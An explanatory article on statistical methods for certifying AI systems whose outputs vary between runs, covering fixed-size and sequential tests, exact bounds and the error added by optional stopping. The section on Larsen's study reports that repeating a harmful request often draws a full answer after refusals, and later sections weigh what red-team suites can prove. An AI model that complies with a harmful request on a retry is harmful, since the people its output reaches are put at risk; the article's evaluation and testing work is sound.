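# Sequential testing for certifying nondeterministic AI systems under a fixed evaluation budget

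## What does it mean to certify a model whose answers vary from run to run?

Certifying an AI system means declaring, based on tests, that it fails less often than a stated limit. Testers can often run each test of ordinary software once, because the same input gives the same output every time. But a large language model, or an agent built on one, may refuse a dangerous request on one run and answer it on the next. Testers therefore estimate its failure rate by running it repeatedly and counting the failures.

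Runs cost money, so evaluators want to know how few are enough. In sequential testing, a statistical method, the evaluator looks at results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The evaluator can reach a verdict with fewer runs than in a test of fixed size, provided the error calculations account for early stopping.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same output.

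In practice, a model's answer can change even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences came from changes in server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token the model ranks highest. With software that kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical, but generation was slower (42 seconds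 against 26 in one test).

Agents act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, so their runs have more places to diverge. Tools time out, web pages change, and every result feeds into the next step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with automated tests, for a total of 60,000 runs across all settings. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten passes through the benchmark, and a spread remained at temperature 0. Results on single tasks varied far more. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that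 operate business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

Averages over a whole benchmark vary less from run to run than results on single tasks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which covers agents that combine images and tools, reports three complete repetitions. Success rates had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, and the ranking of the models did not change. Results on single tasks can still vary widely, since lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel in an average. The repetitions also used the same tasks each time, so they did not capture the variation that comes from drawing different tasks. Even a deterministic model has a failure rate in this sense, because the next request it receives is a matter of chance.

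### How little one run shows

A single run can mislead, because a system that fails half the time will pass one run half the time. Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2026) measured this problem for safety behaviour by giving 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled every response a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew more than one label.

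For Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Larsen examined most closely, a single run agreed with the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. Agreement with the majority of five runs at the same temperature fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

For certification, 92.5% is too favorable a figure, because a majority label leaves out the minority of runs that went wrong. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers. The most common label is "refusal", yet the model complied fully in 15% of runs, and a user who can repeat the request needs only one full answer. Among model-request pairs with any full compliance, the median expected number of attempts before the first full answer was two.

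These models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, and the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. But larger models are inconsistent too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on agent tasks, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran every task five times. All the models had low consistency of outcome, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

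### What the failure rate belongs to

To apply a statistical test, the evaluator scores each run as a failure or not. Suppose that task t comes up with probability w(t) and that the system fails on it with probability q(t). The failure rate p, which is the probability that a run on a newly drawn task fails, is then the sum of w(t) × q(t) over all tasks. If the runs are independent, they behave like tosses of a coin that lands on "failure" with probability p. Reusing the same few tasks can break this independence.

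Very different systems can have the same value of p. One system might fail each task in 1% of runs, while another always fails the same 1% of tasks and never fails the rest. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate cannot distinguish these systems. A certificate that only bounds p cannot distinguish them either.

The value of p depends on the scaffold, the task distribution and the grader as well as the model. The scaffold is the software that feeds the model its instructions and gives it tools. According to Epoch AI's *Why Benchmarking Is Hard*, changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The same open model also scored lower when the company hosting it cut responses short or returned errors.

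The task distribution is the population of tasks from which the evaluator draws. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. Certifying a model for the wider population requires tasks that represent it, and repeating a few convenient tasks many times does not make them representative.

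The grader determines what counts as failure, and its influence can exceed that of the other three. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated tests' pass rate. That figure is already adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted. A certificate based on the automated tests would therefore not show that a model meets the maintainers' standard. Any certificate has to name the grader, model version, settings, scaffold and source of the tasks, and a change in any of these requires a new test.

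### Two rates and two errors

Suppose an evaluator decides that a failure rate of 5% or more is unacceptable. No finite number of runs can guarantee that every system below 5% passes and every other system fails, because a system at 4.9% and a system at 5.1% produce almost identical results. The evaluator therefore sets an unacceptable rate, which a certificate must rule out, and a lower acceptable rate, at which a system should normally pass. All the calculations here use an unacceptable rate of 5% and an acceptable rate of 1%.

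Factories have long used a similar pair of quality levels to judge a batch of goods from a sample. The producer wants a high chance of acceptance for batches at the "acceptable quality level", and the consumer sets a worse level to protect against poor batches, as NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* explains.

Two mistakes are possible. A false pass means certifying a system whose failure rate is at or above the unacceptable rate, and its probability is alpha. A false fail means refusing to certify a system whose failure rate is at or below the acceptable rate, and its probability is beta. The example limits alpha to at most 5% and beta to at most 10%. These limits are illustrative, since the right values for a safety threshold depend on how serious each mistake would be. The 5% limit on alpha is separate from the unacceptable failure rate, which also happens to be 5%. Power is the probability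 of certifying a system at the acceptable rate, which is 1 minus beta, or at least 90% here.

The test gives no guarantee for systems with rates between 1% and 5%. A system at 3% may pass or fail, and neither result counts as an error, because 3% is above 1% and below 5%. Moving the two rates closer together narrows this range but requires more runs.

A certificate is a statement that the failure rate is below the unacceptable rate, issued under a procedure with a known false-pass probability. Besides pass and fail, an evaluation can end unresolved, when the budget runs out before the evidence supports either verdict. An unresolved system gets no certificate, so if its failure rate was acceptable, the outcome counts against the test's power.

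Alpha is the share of unacceptable systems that pass, not the chance that a certified system is unacceptable. If 100 systems are tested with alpha at 5%, 90 of them might have an unacceptable failure rate of 5% and the other 10 an acceptable rate of 1%. On average, 4.5 of the 90 pass and so do 9 of the 10, so a third of the certificates go to unacceptable systems even though the test holds alpha at 5%. How far to trust an individual certificate therefore also depends on what sort of systems are submitted for testing.

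### Three ways to weigh the same runs

Take 20 independent runs without a failure. Statisticians have several measures of what such a result is worth.

The p-value is the probability of results at least as favourable as these if the failure rate were 5%. A system with that failure rate has no failures in 20 runs with probability 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36. This is far too high to certify the system, which requires a p-value no higher than alpha, 0.05.

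A 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is calculated by a method that gives a value at or above the true rate in at least 95% of evaluations. For 20 runs without failure, the bound is the failure rate p at which (1 − p)^20 = 0.05, or about 14%. This is too high for certification, which requires a bound below 5%. In this simple form, both the bound and the p-value assume that the evaluator chose to do 20 runs beforehand.

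The likelihood ratio compares two candidate failure rates. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes it as a measure of how much more likely one value is than another to produce the actual sample. Twenty clean runs have probability 0.82 at an acceptable failure rate of 1% and 0.36 at an unacceptable rate of 5%, so they are about 2.3 times as probable under the acceptable rate. A single clean run gives a ratio of 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. A failure is five times as probable under the unacceptable rate, and it takes about 39 clean runs to offset one.

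### The wartime origin of stopping early

The theory of stopping early came out of weapons testing. During the Second World War, Columbia University had a Statistical Research Group whose work included advising the US military on ordnance trials that called for thousands of rounds. Garret Schuyler, a captain in the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, objected that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that a new design was plainly worse or better than hoped, and he wanted a rule, set in advance, for when to stop. W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, worked on the problem with the economist Milton Friedman in 1943 before they took it to Abraham Wald, who was more expert in mathematical statistics. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes Wallis's recollection that Wald expected little to come of it, but telephoned two days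 after their meeting to say that such tests existed, that they were more powerful than existing ones, and that he knew how to construct them. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) stops when the likelihood ratio crosses an upper or a lower boundary. The authorities kept it secret for a time, and the full theory appeared in June 1945 as Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the underlying idea to a 1929 inspection scheme by Dodge and Romig, which accepted very good batches and rejected very bad ones after a small first sample, and took a second sample only from borderline batches.

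### Runs, caps and budgets

An evaluator can limit the size of a test in several ways. One is to fix the number of runs, carry out exactly that many, and read the result at the end. Another is to set a maximum number of runs, which allows the evaluator to stop earlier, but the test may end unresolved.

A budget in tokens or money is harder to handle, because nobody knows in advance how many runs it will cover. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested used about 426,000 tokens a run on average, so 100 million tokens would cover about 235 such runs. Rabanser and colleagues found that token use varied widely between repeated runs of the same task, and that for most models it became less predictable as tasks grew harder. If an agent that gets stuck keeps trying, failing runs use more tokens than successful ones, and the run that the budget cuts off is more likely than most to be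 a failure. Leaving that run out would bias the verdict in the system's favor.

One remedy is to give each run its own token allowance and count a run that exhausts it as a failure. This rule then becomes part of the definition of p. With an allowance of one million tokens per run, the budget of 100 million guarantees at least 100 runs, so it works like an ordinary cap on the number of runs. A US military handbook on reliability testing, cited by Wojton and colleagues, recommends planning a sequential test around its maximum permitted length, because a plan based on the expected stopping point can overrun in time and cost.

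## How many runs does a test of fixed size need?

In a test of fixed size, the evaluator settles two numbers before the first run: how many runs to do, and how many failures to tolerate. The simplest plan tolerates none. If a system fails at rate p and its runs are independent, all n runs come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A system exactly at the unacceptable rate p1 therefore passes with probability (1 − p1)^n, and a worse system passes less often. To keep false passes within alpha, the evaluator needs

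(1 − p1)^n ≤ alpha, which means n ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(1 − p1).

With p1 and alpha both at 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59 clean runs. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

### The rule of three

These numbers are all close to 3 divided by the failure rate p, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Conversely, after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

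Doctors know this as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. The approximation is good even for small samples. After 20 clean runs it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

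The bound is the highest rate that fits the data, and it can lie far above any sensible estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known 0.15% risk of the old agent. Even with no serious reactions, it would take about 2,000 patients to show that the new agent is as safe as the old one. Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the data with prior knowledge, and with a starting belief centred on the old agent's risk they get a 95% limit of 0.11%. Much of this reduction comes from the starting belief, so the result will only persuade people who share that belief.

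Nuclear engineers also use 59 runs. They simulate an accident 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and record the highest value of some quantity, such as peak temperature. They can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible outcomes lie at or below that value. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute introduced the underlying formula to the field in the early 1990s. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) objects that the method does not exclude rare violations of a safety limit. Likewise, an AI system that completes 59 runs without failing may still fail almost once in 20.

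### The exact bound when some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the evaluator can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly alpha:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = alpha, summed over i from 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. At any failure rate above p, k or fewer failures would be even less likely. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure rule, (1 − p)^n = alpha. One failure in 59 runs raises the bound from just under 5% to 7.8%, so the system gets no certificate.

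Statistical software computes the bound as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound to vet control software whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret, and certifies a system only if the bound is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee requires independent runs, so *CORE-RL* resets the simulator and draws fresh noise for every run.

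The bound needs no large-sample approximation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a short proof that the bound's error probability stays within the stated limit at every sample size. The bound is slightly cautious because failures come in whole numbers. A plan with 58 clean runs has a false-pass probability of 5.1% and a plan with 59 has 4.8%, and no plan of this kind has a value in between.

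### Why a zero-failure plan is harsh

A plan that requires 59 runs with no failures rarely passes bad systems, but it fails too many good ones. A system with the acceptable failure rate of 1% passes with probability 0.99^59, or 55%. The false-fail probability is therefore 45%, far above the limit of 10%. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate below about 0.18%.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses a plan that allows no failures. Each test unit is a long input with about 43,700 events, and a model passes only if it reads every event correctly. With 299 passes and no failures, the lower bound on the pass rate exceeds 99% by only 0.003 percentage points. A single failure would lower the bound to 98.4%, and a plan that allows one failure needs 473 units to keep it above 99%.

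A test that tolerates failures needs more runs, because a bad system is more likely to pass it by luck than a test with the same number of runs that tolerates none. The table gives the smallest number of runs that keeps false passes within 5% for each number of tolerated failures.

| Runs | Failures tolerated | Chance that a system at 5% passes | Chance that a system at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
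| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 93% |

The shortest plan that meets both error limits uses 153 runs and allows at most three failures. A plan that allows only two failures, for instance, needs at least 124 runs to avoid passing too many bad systems, but at 124 runs it already fails too many good ones, and adding runs would fail even more. A system with a 3% failure rate, which is between the good and bad rates, passes the 153-run plan about 32% of the time.

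The evaluator has to choose one row before starting. If they plan for 59 runs, see one failure and then extend the test to 93, they are following neither plan, so the stated false-pass probability no longer holds.

### How the number of runs grows

When both failure rates shrink by the same factor, the number of runs needed grows by that factor. A test that allows at most three failures needs about 1,550 runs to distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%, ten times as many as it needs to distinguish 5% from 1%.

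Moving the two rates closer together is more expensive. The share of failures in n runs typically misses the true rate by about √(p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling the runs only halves the error. To tell two rates apart, the evaluator has to make this error small compared with the gap between them, and the number of runs therefore grows as one over the square of the gap. For false passes of 5% and false fails of 10%, an approximate formula is

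n ≈ [(1.645 × √(p1(1 − p1)) + 1.282 × √(p0(1 − p0))) / (p1 − p0)]²,

where p0 is the acceptable rate and the two multipliers come from the normal distribution. For 5% and 1% it gives 148, close to the exact 153. If the unacceptable rate stays at 5% and the acceptable rate rises to 3%, the evaluator needs about 830 runs. An acceptable rate of 4% takes about 3,700 runs, and 4.5% takes about 15,600.

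A budget of 100 million tokens allows about 235 coding-agent runs. That is enough for the 153-run plan but far too few to distinguish 5% from 3%.

Halving the margin of error also takes about four times as many runs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) lists 320 cases for measuring a 70% success rate to within 5 percentage points, and 1,288 for 2.5 points.

### Why ordinary error bars fail at low rates

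Many AI evaluations compute error bars from the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. The usual 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of runs. Statisticians call this the Wald interval, after the same Abraham Wald, but it is separate from his sequential test.

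If no run fails, the observed failure rate is zero and the interval has zero width. Taken literally, that interval would mean that one clean run proves a system never fails. For this reason, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) both use the Wilson interval instead, which keeps a sensible width when the observed rate is zero.

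The Wald interval is also unreliable after a failure or two. If a sample happens to contain few failures, the estimated failure rate is low, and the error bar is small because the formula calculates it from that estimate. Suppose an evaluator does 59 runs and certifies any system whose one-sided 95% Wald bound is below 5%. One failure gives a bound of 4.5%, so systems pass with no failures or one. A system with a true failure rate of 5% then passes about 20% of the time, four times the 5% that a 95% bound should allow.

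Simulations show the same weakness. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, generated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on average, but coverage was much lower at extreme success rates. For success rates near 1 and fewer than 50 cases, Anglin found that coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never fell below 95%.

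Bowyer and colleagues nevertheless consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious, and they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. This is sensible advice for describing a model's performance, where needlessly wide error bars are a drawback. An evaluator who issues a certificate, however, promises a maximum false-pass probability. The one-sided Wilson bound drops below 5% after 52 clean runs, but a system with a failure rate of 5% still passes that test 6.9% of the time. The Bayesian bound with a uniform prior drops below 5% after 58 clean runs, with a false-pass probability of 5.1%. An evaluator who has promised 5% needs the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, which takes one more run than the Bayesian bound and seven more than Wilson's.

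### What a clean red-team result can prove

Red-team suites are sets of prompts that testers use to try to draw harmful output from a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated for eight published safety suites what can be concluded if a model produces no harmful output. Kaur tested no models and assumed the harm rates. The only input specific to each suite was its number of prompts. Two of the suites do not measure harmful output. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

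The audit's central concept is the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses on a given budget. Kaur mostly compares a harm rate with half that rate. The strongest possible evidence for the lower rate is a test with no harmful responses, so the ceiling in that direction is the likelihood ratio for that result. On AdvBench, a suite of 520 prompts, that result is about 14 times as probable at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Rescoring the same responses or combining the scores differently cannot raise the ceiling.

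A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts will often pass every prompt in a test suite. The chance of this is 73.1% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 59.4% on AdvBench, and 12.2% on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts. Passing all 313 StrongREJECT prompts does support the weaker claim that the harm rate is below about 1%. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. Some failures are too rare to rule out with any feasible sample.

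Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more prompts than bounding one model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 3,679 prompts per model to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, which is far more than any of the suites contains.

Kaur also works out when a single harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean sheet. If the two hypotheses are a harm rate p and a fraction r of it, the two results carry equal weight at about

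p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, finding exactly one harmful output shifts the odds between the two rates as much as finding none when the higher rate is 0.133%. Below that, one harmful output shifts them more. If the higher rate is 0.1%, for example, one harmful output multiplies the odds of that rate by 1.54, while none divides them by 1.3. The 0.133% threshold depends on the hypotheses, and would be 0.19% with the fivefold difference between rates in the running example.

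At higher rates, seeing no harmful outputs is stronger evidence, but the comparison becomes less natural. Above about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, even one harmful output in 520 prompts favors the safer hypothesis, because the worse hypothesis predicts more failures. At 1%, both results favor the safer hypothesis, though seeing no harmful outputs favors it more strongly.

### Are the prompts independent trials?

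All these figures treat each prompt as an independent trial. Kaur acknowledges that real suites contain groups of similar prompts, which tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation within a group, which is 1 if prompts in the same group always give the same result. With ten prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Ruling out a rate of 1% then requires about 568 prompts instead of 299, which is more than AdvBench, StrongREJECT or the 400-prompt *HarmBench* (2024) contains.

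AdvBench is especially repetitive. *HarmBench* counted only 58 distinct behaviors among AdvBench's 520 prompts, or about nine prompts for each. A red-teamer interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also complained that many of the prompts differ only superficially. If all prompts for a behavior gave the same result, a model with a 1% harm rate would produce no harmful responses on the test 56% of the time, compared with 0.5% if all 520 prompts were independent.

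That is the extreme case, since rewording a request can change a model's answer. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured correlations on two benchmarks of ordinary skills. The correlation was 0.74 between variants of the same math template and about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software project. With nine prompts per group, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 75 independent prompts at the first correlation and about 400 at the second. Seventy-five is far too few to rule out a 1% rate, but 400 is enough. Rare harmful outputs may cluster differently from wrong answers in math or coding, so the audit's favorable verdict on AdvBench at 1% depends on a correlation that Kaur illustrates but does not measure.

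Ignoring such a correlation can make error bars much too narrow. When Qiu drew 100 math problems from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. The problem is milder in other suites. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, a check for near-duplicates reduced 200 harm queries to 162 effectively unique ones, so intervals that assume independence are too narrow by a factor of 1.11. But a check of the wording cannot detect prompts that look different and still make the model fail in the same way.

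Repeating a prompt raises the same issue. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports on models that played the same games many times from the same prompts. Accounting for the shared prompts widened the error bars by a median factor of 4.1, a design effect of about 17.

Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can estimate how many prompts are dangerous but not how often a user would receive a harmful response. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by models with tools, handles repeated responses more carefully. It reports exact bounds for all responses as well as results that count each template once. In the 153-run plan,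 an evaluator can avoid the problem of repeated responses by drawing 153 tasks independently and running each one once.

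## What goes wrong when evaluators look at the results and then decide whether to continue?

Test results arrive one at a time, and an evaluator who can see them is tempted to stop when they look good and continue when they do not, instead of keeping to the planned number of runs. Deciding whether to continue a test after seeing its results so far is called optional stopping. It raises the false-pass probability even if the evaluator does every calculation correctly.

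### Four chances to pass

Suppose an evaluator recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound after every run and certifies the system as soon as the bound falls to 5%. That can happen at run 59 with no failures, at run 93 with one, at run 124 with two, or at run 153 with three. Checking after every run up to 153 is therefore equivalent to checking only at those four points. Each check would be a valid plan on its own, with a false-pass probability of at most 5%, but the system is certified if it passes any one of them.

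A system whose true failure rate is 5% has a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of completing 59 runs without a failure. To pass at run 93, it must fail exactly once in the first 59 runs, which happens 15.1% of the time, and then complete 34 clean runs, which happens 17.5% of the time. The probability of both is 2.6%, so allowing the extra runs adds 2.6 percentage points to the system's chance of passing.

To pass at run 124, the system must fail exactly twice in the first 93 runs and then complete the next 31 without failing. At least one of the two failures must fall in the first 59 runs, or the system would already have passed at run 59. The two failures can fall in C(93, 2) − C(34, 2) = 3,717 ways, which have a combined probability of 8.7%. The last row of the table is calculated the same way.

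| Certified at run | Failures | Chance of having that many failures at the previous look, with no certificate yet | Chance that all runs since then are clean | False passes added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 100% | 4.8% (59 runs) | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 15.1% | 17.5% (34 runs) | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 8.7% | 20.4% (31 runs) | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 6.0% | 22.6% (29 runs) | 1.4% | 10.6% |

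The evaluator promised a false-pass probability of 5%, but the actual probability is 10.6%. This is less than the sum of the four plans' separate false-pass probabilities, almost 20%, because the looks share most of their runs, and a system that by chance has few failures at one look tends to have few at the next. Adding a fifth look at run 181 that allows up to four failures would raise the probability to 11.7%.

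In the earlier example of 100 systems, 90 of them unacceptable, the rule raises the share of certificates that go to unacceptable systems from a third to about half. It is tempting because a system at the acceptable rate of 1% passes 94.9% of the time, slightly more often than under the fixed plan of 153 runs, and needs only about 84 runs on average.

### The general result

Medical statisticians calculated the size of this effect for clinical trials, in which doctors watch the results as patients are treated. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published figures for several kinds of data in 1969. A single significance test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference between two equally good treatments 5% of the time. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates how this chance grows when researchers repeat the test at equal intervals as data accumulate and stop at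 the first significant result. It is 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000.

Pocock's table is for normally distributed measurements, but pass-or-fail data behave similarly. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) used simulation to repeat the 1969 calculation for coin tosses. Testing a fair coin after every toss at a nominal 5% significance level gave a false finding of bias within 50 tosses in 17% of simulations and within 150 tosses in 26%.

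The false positive rate also depends on how the looks are spaced. Course slides from the University of Washington (2023) give 14.2% for five equally spaced looks and 22.6% for the worst case, in which the five results are independent of each other. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, gives about 19% for five looks, which is the rate for ten equally spaced looks.

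Checking results repeatedly also produces false rankings on AI leaderboards. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions, with the results checked 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked some model above another in 30% to 51% of simulations, compared with less than 4% when the results were checked once, as planned. A test designed to remain valid under any stopping rule made this error in 1.6% of simulations.

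Researchers often look at interim results without a rule for what to do next. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 had analyzed results before the end, and 22 of the 38 whose researchers answered a question about stopping rules had none. McPherson explained the danger of repeated looks to doctors in a 1974 note. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, he also gave stricter thresholds that keep the overall error at 5% if researchers plan the looks in advance.

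### Why unlimited looking always succeeds

With no limit on the number of runs, an evaluator who keeps testing at an unadjusted 5% level is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. If the evaluator looks after 100 runs, then after 10,000, then after a million, about 99% of the runs are new each time, so each result is almost independent of the previous one. Each look therefore adds a nearly independent 5% chance of error, and with endless looks at least one error is certain.

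The law of the iterated logarithm, which the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin first stated in 1924, makes this precise. Let

z = (failures − np) / √(np(1 − p)),

which measures how far the number of failures in n runs lies from its expected value, in standard deviations. A test for a low failure rate at the 5% level rejects the rate p when z falls below about −1.645. By Khinchin's law, z returns again and again to the neighborhood of −√(2 ln ln n), and also to the same distance above zero. This distance grows without limit, so z will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

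It grows very slowly, from 1.75 at 100 runs to 2.29 at a million, so after 1,000 looks a true hypothesis has still not been rejected almost half the time. Capping the number of runs therefore limits the increase in false passes, but in the four-look example, the false-pass probability can double even with a cap of 153 runs.

### How the error enters AI evaluations

The crudest form of this mistake is to repeat a whole batch until one has no failures. A system with a 5% failure rate passes at least one of five 59-run batches with probability 1 − (1 − 0.048)^5, or 22%. After 14 batches the chance is 50%. Repeating batches is worse than repeatedly checking one growing sample, because each new batch discards the earlier failures. If the fifth batch is the first without failures, the complete record typically contains about 12 failures in 295 runs. The upper bound on the failure rate from that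 record is about 6.5%, so the system should not get a certificate.

Drug manufacturers have done the same with failed batches of medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this "testing into compliance" in its guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). The FDA wants companies to fix the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result, including failures.

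Adding runs after a near miss makes a false pass more likely. An evaluator who plans 59 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 93 raises the false-pass probability from 4.8% to 7.5%. *One optional observation inflates α by 100/√n per cent* (2007) shows that allowing even one optional extra observation raises the error rate by roughly that percentage of its original value. With 100 observations, a 5% error rate becomes about 5.5%.

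*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes that undisclosed extensions do any harm. It argues that a researcher who reports only the final sample makes a claim about tests of that size, so earlier unreported looks are irrelevant. A test with exactly 93 runs and at most one failure does have a false-pass probability of 5.0%. But a certificate is a claim about the evaluator's whole procedure. If evaluators routinely extend their tests, 7.5% of systems at the unacceptable rate get certificates, whether or not the extensions are reported.

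Excluding failures can do more damage than extending the test. Suppose an agent fails, and the evaluator examines the log, blames a network fault and replaces the run. If the evaluator would excuse one genuine failure in this way, a system with a 5% failure rate passes the 59-run plan 19% of the time. Some exclusions are legitimate, since servers do go down. But an evaluator who investigates only the failures will never discover the faults that produced a lucky pass. The agent may also have caused the crash or timeout, in which case the run should count as a failure.

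The FDA allows a laboratory to invalidate a result only if someone has observed and documented an event that can reasonably explain it. If the investigation finds no cause, the result counts in full. Graham (2018), an inspector for the UK regulator, writes in *Out of Specification Guidance* that the most common deficiency is invalidating a bad result based on theories without real evidence. For AI evaluations, a sound equivalent would be to list, before the first run, the error codes that void a run whether it passed or failed.

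Evaluators can also choose among prompts or scaffolds after seeing the results. If they test a model in five scaffolds, each with a true failure rate of 5%, the chance that at least one scaffold has 59 clean runs to report is again 22%. They can avoid this by choosing the scaffold first and then testing it on fresh runs, or by requiring 90 clean runs for each scaffold, which cuts the false-pass probability to 1% per scaffold and at most 5% overall. Dropping the prompts that caused failures is harder to correct for, because it changes the task distribution to one on which the model is already known to do well.

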